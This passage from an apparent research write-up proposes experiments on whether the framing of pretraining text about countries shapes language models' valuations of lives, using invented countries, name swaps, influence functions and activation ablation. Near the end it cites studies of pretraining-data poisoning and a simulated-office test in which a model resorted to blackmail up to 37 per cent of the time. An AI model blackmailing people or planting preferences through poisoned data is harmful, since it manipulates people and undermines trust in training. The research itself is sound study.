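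The new text should go into the base model, before post-training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) found that adding documents about invented things to a finished assistant does a lot of damage. One such model gave the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, a 53 per cent chance of being real, up from 3 per cent. The study also measured how consistently models prefer one outcome to another, on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 100 (always choosing the same way). Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 84.8 to 41.6. Such a drop would make any ranking of countries hard to interpret.

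Before looking at the model's choices, researchers need to check that the training worked. The model should state each country's income and child deaths with equal accuracy under every framing. It should also give words such as "rescue" a higher probability after the names of countries with the rescue framing. If it doesn't, the experiment has not tested whether such associations affect choices.

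Researchers should also ask the model about things the documents leave out, such as how many people in each country go hungry. A model might infer from the rescue framing that hunger is widespread and then apply a rule about helping the worse off. The wording would still have caused the choice, but through a mistaken belief. Repeating the choices with the same hunger figure given for every country would help distinguish this from a bare association.

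The 40 countries make 780 pairs, or 1,560 questions when the model sees each pair in both orders. Suppose the researchers calculate, for each country, how much more often the model saves its people under the rescue framing than under the plain one. If these differences have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, their average over the 40 countries has a standard error of $12/\sqrt{40}$, or 1.9 points, and a margin of error of about 4 points. The true margin is probably larger, because all 40 differences come from the same four training runs.

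The need explanation predicts that the rescue framing raises a country's value the most. The sentiment explanation predicts that admiration raises it and threat lowers it. If the model only uses its knowledge of poverty, it will favour the poor countries under every framing. The moral-argument explanation also predicts that framing has no effect, since none of the documents contain arguments.

Once each copy has learned the new text, researchers should give it brief practice with A-or-B questions on other subjects and then test it. They should then give all four copies the same post-training, with no mention of the invented countries, and test them again. An effect at both stages would support the hypothesis most clearly. An effect only after post-training would suggest that post-training teaches the model to use associations it already had. If framing shifts choices by less than, say, 5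 points at both stages, and the margin of error is small enough to rule out a larger effect, then wording alone does not produce the valuations in that model.

This strict version leaves out part of framing, because writers also choose which facts to mention. A second version could keep each country's facts the same but vary how often they appear, with the flood in 60 per cent of the documents about one country and 5 per cent of those about another. If an effect appeared only in this second version, the likely cause would be the choice of topics, which is where newspapers' coverage of Africa seems to differ most from other coverage.

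### Changing text about real countries

Swapping the names of two countries brings the test closer to real training text. The best pair would have similar incomes but very different coverage. Swapping every mention would be pointless, because the model would learn each country under the other's name. Researchers should therefore swap the names only in reports on disasters and aid, and leave encyclopaedia articles and economic statistics unchanged.

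A simple search and replace creates nonsense. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives an example in which swapping gendered words makes a text call a queen named Elizabeth "he" and "king". Researchers who move a Pakistani flood to another country also have to change the cities, rivers and politicians in the report. Missing related words can leave part of the association in place, as could happen if researchers swapped "Pakistan" but forgot "Karachi". In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), swapping gendered words reduced bias on a measure that used such words, but not on the matching measure that used people's first names.

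The swap can show whether the text around a real country's name affects how a model values that country's people, even when the model has learned many other things about them. Any effect could come from either the wording or the facts, because the model may come to believe that the floods happened in the other country.

Removing documents is harder because a proper test requires training a model from scratch. A model that has finished most of its pretraining has already learned from the aid reports. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip. Researchers could combine the two removal experiments in four runs: one with all the text, one without aid documents, one without moral arguments and one without either. At 20,000 hours each, the four runs would take about 80,000 hours.

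Removing text may also have only a weak effect. In Tice and colleagues' results, taking out most text about AI cut harmful choices by 14 points, while adding good examples cut them by 36. A fifth run with twice as many aid documents would therefore be useful. If aid text raises a country's value, that value should rise with the number of aid documents, from the run with none to the run with double.

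Filtering every moral argument out of the training text is difficult because people repeat them in opinion columns, forum posts and school essays. One way to check the filter is to ask the trained model to explain Peter Singer's argument about distant suffering. If it still can, the filter has failed, and a preference for poor countries could still come from text like Singer's. If the filter works and the model still has the preference, moral arguments in the training text are a less likely explanation for it.

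### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

Influence functions, which Ai2's partners used on Olmo 3, offer a cheaper way to choose which documents to change. They estimate what would happen to an answer if training gave one document slightly more weight:

$$I(d) = -\nabla_\theta \log p(a)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(d)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's internal numbers, $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$, and $L(d)$ is the model's prediction error on document $d$. Each $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change in $\theta$ that most quickly increases the quantity after it. $H$ describes how the total training error curves around the finished model. A large positive score means that learning from the document makes the answer more likely. For choices about lives, $a$ could be the letter of the option that saves the Nigerians.

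For a large model, $H$ is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. The formula also describes a tiny change to one document, but if ten thousand aid reports say much the same thing, removing any one changes almost nothing, while removing them all might change the ranking. A high score for a report on cholera in Nigeria does not show whether the facts or the wording mattered.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses a design that could help with this last problem. Researchers selected 1,600 of 64,000 post-training examples by their estimated influence on whether a small OLMo 2 model declines to answer. They then retrained the model after deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting the responses to decline or to comply. For countries, researchers could select the pretraining documents estimated to most increase a model's preference for saving Nigerians,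 then either delete them or rewrite them in plain language with the same facts. If deleting the documents lowers Nigeria's value but rewriting them does not, the effect probably comes from the facts rather than the wording.

### Altering the model's internal activity

Another method changes the model while it reads the question and leaves the training text alone. As a model processes the word "Nigeria", it represents it as a long list of numbers, $h$. Researchers can look for a direction $v$ in these numbers that stands for suffering, for example by subtracting the average for sentences about people who are safe from the average for sentences about people in danger. With $v$ scaled to length 1, they can remove that part of the representation:

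$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If the model then favours Nigerians less, something in that direction was affecting its choice.

Researchers can also copy a model's internal activity from one question into another. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) applies this technique to GPT-2, using sentences such as "The nurse said that" and matching ones about a man. Copying activity from one part of the network at a time shows which parts affect whether the model continues with "he" or "she". To study countries, researchers could run the same question with "Haiti" and with "Singapore" and copy the activity at the country's name from one run into the other.

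It is hard to tell what the direction $v$ represents. Sentences about people in danger often concern poor countries, so $v$ may represent poverty as well as suffering. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) offers a partial check by turning an altered representation back into text, so that researchers can read what else has changed. The paper applied this method to gender in short biographies, using a model trained on passages of only 64 tokens. Removing a random direction of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the network. In their experiment on place names, Chen and colleagues blocked the model's access to the name, so they didn't need to find a direction, but this removes everything the name conveys.

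The invented countries offer a better way to find $v$. Since each country has the same facts in all four copies of the model, researchers could compare, within each copy, countries given the rescue framing with equally poor ones given the plain framing. Averaged over many names, the difference should reflect framing and little else. They could then remove that difference when the same model processes "Nigeria" or "Pakistan". If those countries' value fell, this would connect the artificial experiment to the real ranking, but only if the model represents rescue in the same way for real and invented countries.

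### Would the results apply to frontier models?

Frontier models are much larger than most models in these experiments and go through far more post-training. Size alone may not tell us much about whether these results apply to them, because the evidence on its effect is mixed. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that, among models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, a preference between two named companies survived post-training less well in larger models. Baines and colleagues found that their documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose they tried, but had strong effects on larger models of up to about 110 billion parameters.

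Commercial models show a pattern similar to the one Waight and colleagues produced by training Llama. GPT-4o's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese than in English 84 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5. The effect of text therefore does not always fade in more capable models. But nobody outside OpenAI can change those models' training text, so this comparison shows only a correlation.

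The kind of post-training may matter more than the size of the model. When Baines and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning instead of example answers, the documents about the charter had much less effect. Versions that could reason first often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but then chose profit. A small experiment that uses only example answers could therefore overstate how much of framing's effect survives in a frontier model.

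Continued training is a reasonable substitute for pretraining from scratch in at least one case. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI either throughout training or only in the last 1 per cent. After post-training, the models made harmful choices 13.2 and 15.2 per cent of the time, respectively. The same may not hold for countries, because a model near the end of pretraining already has many associations with a country such as Nigeria that new text would have to overcome.

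Nutter and colleagues developed a shortcut that makes larger models easier to test. They train the base model on new documents, record how its parameters change, and add those changes to the finished assistant. The shortcut worked on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, but had a smaller effect than training the assistant directly. It reduced the model's firmness of preference from 67.7 to 63.4, while direct training reduced it to 56.8.

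The shortcut skips the stage at which post-training might erase the effect. Nutter and colleagues tested it on a 120-billion-parameter model, using documents meant to teach good values, and measured how often the model resorted to blackmail in a simulated office. The rate was 1.2 per cent with the shortcut, 31.5 per cent when the model learned from the documents before post-training, and 37 per cent when it never had them. Applied to countries, the shortcut could show that framing can create a preference in a large model, but not that the preference would survive normal training.

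Text about real countries is also much more varied than text about the invented ones. Researchers could account for this by using the rescue framing in all the documents about some invented countries, half the documents about others and a tenth of the documents about the rest. If the effect appears only when nearly every document uses that framing, it could hardly explain Nigeria's rank, since text about Nigeria also covers music, football and elections.
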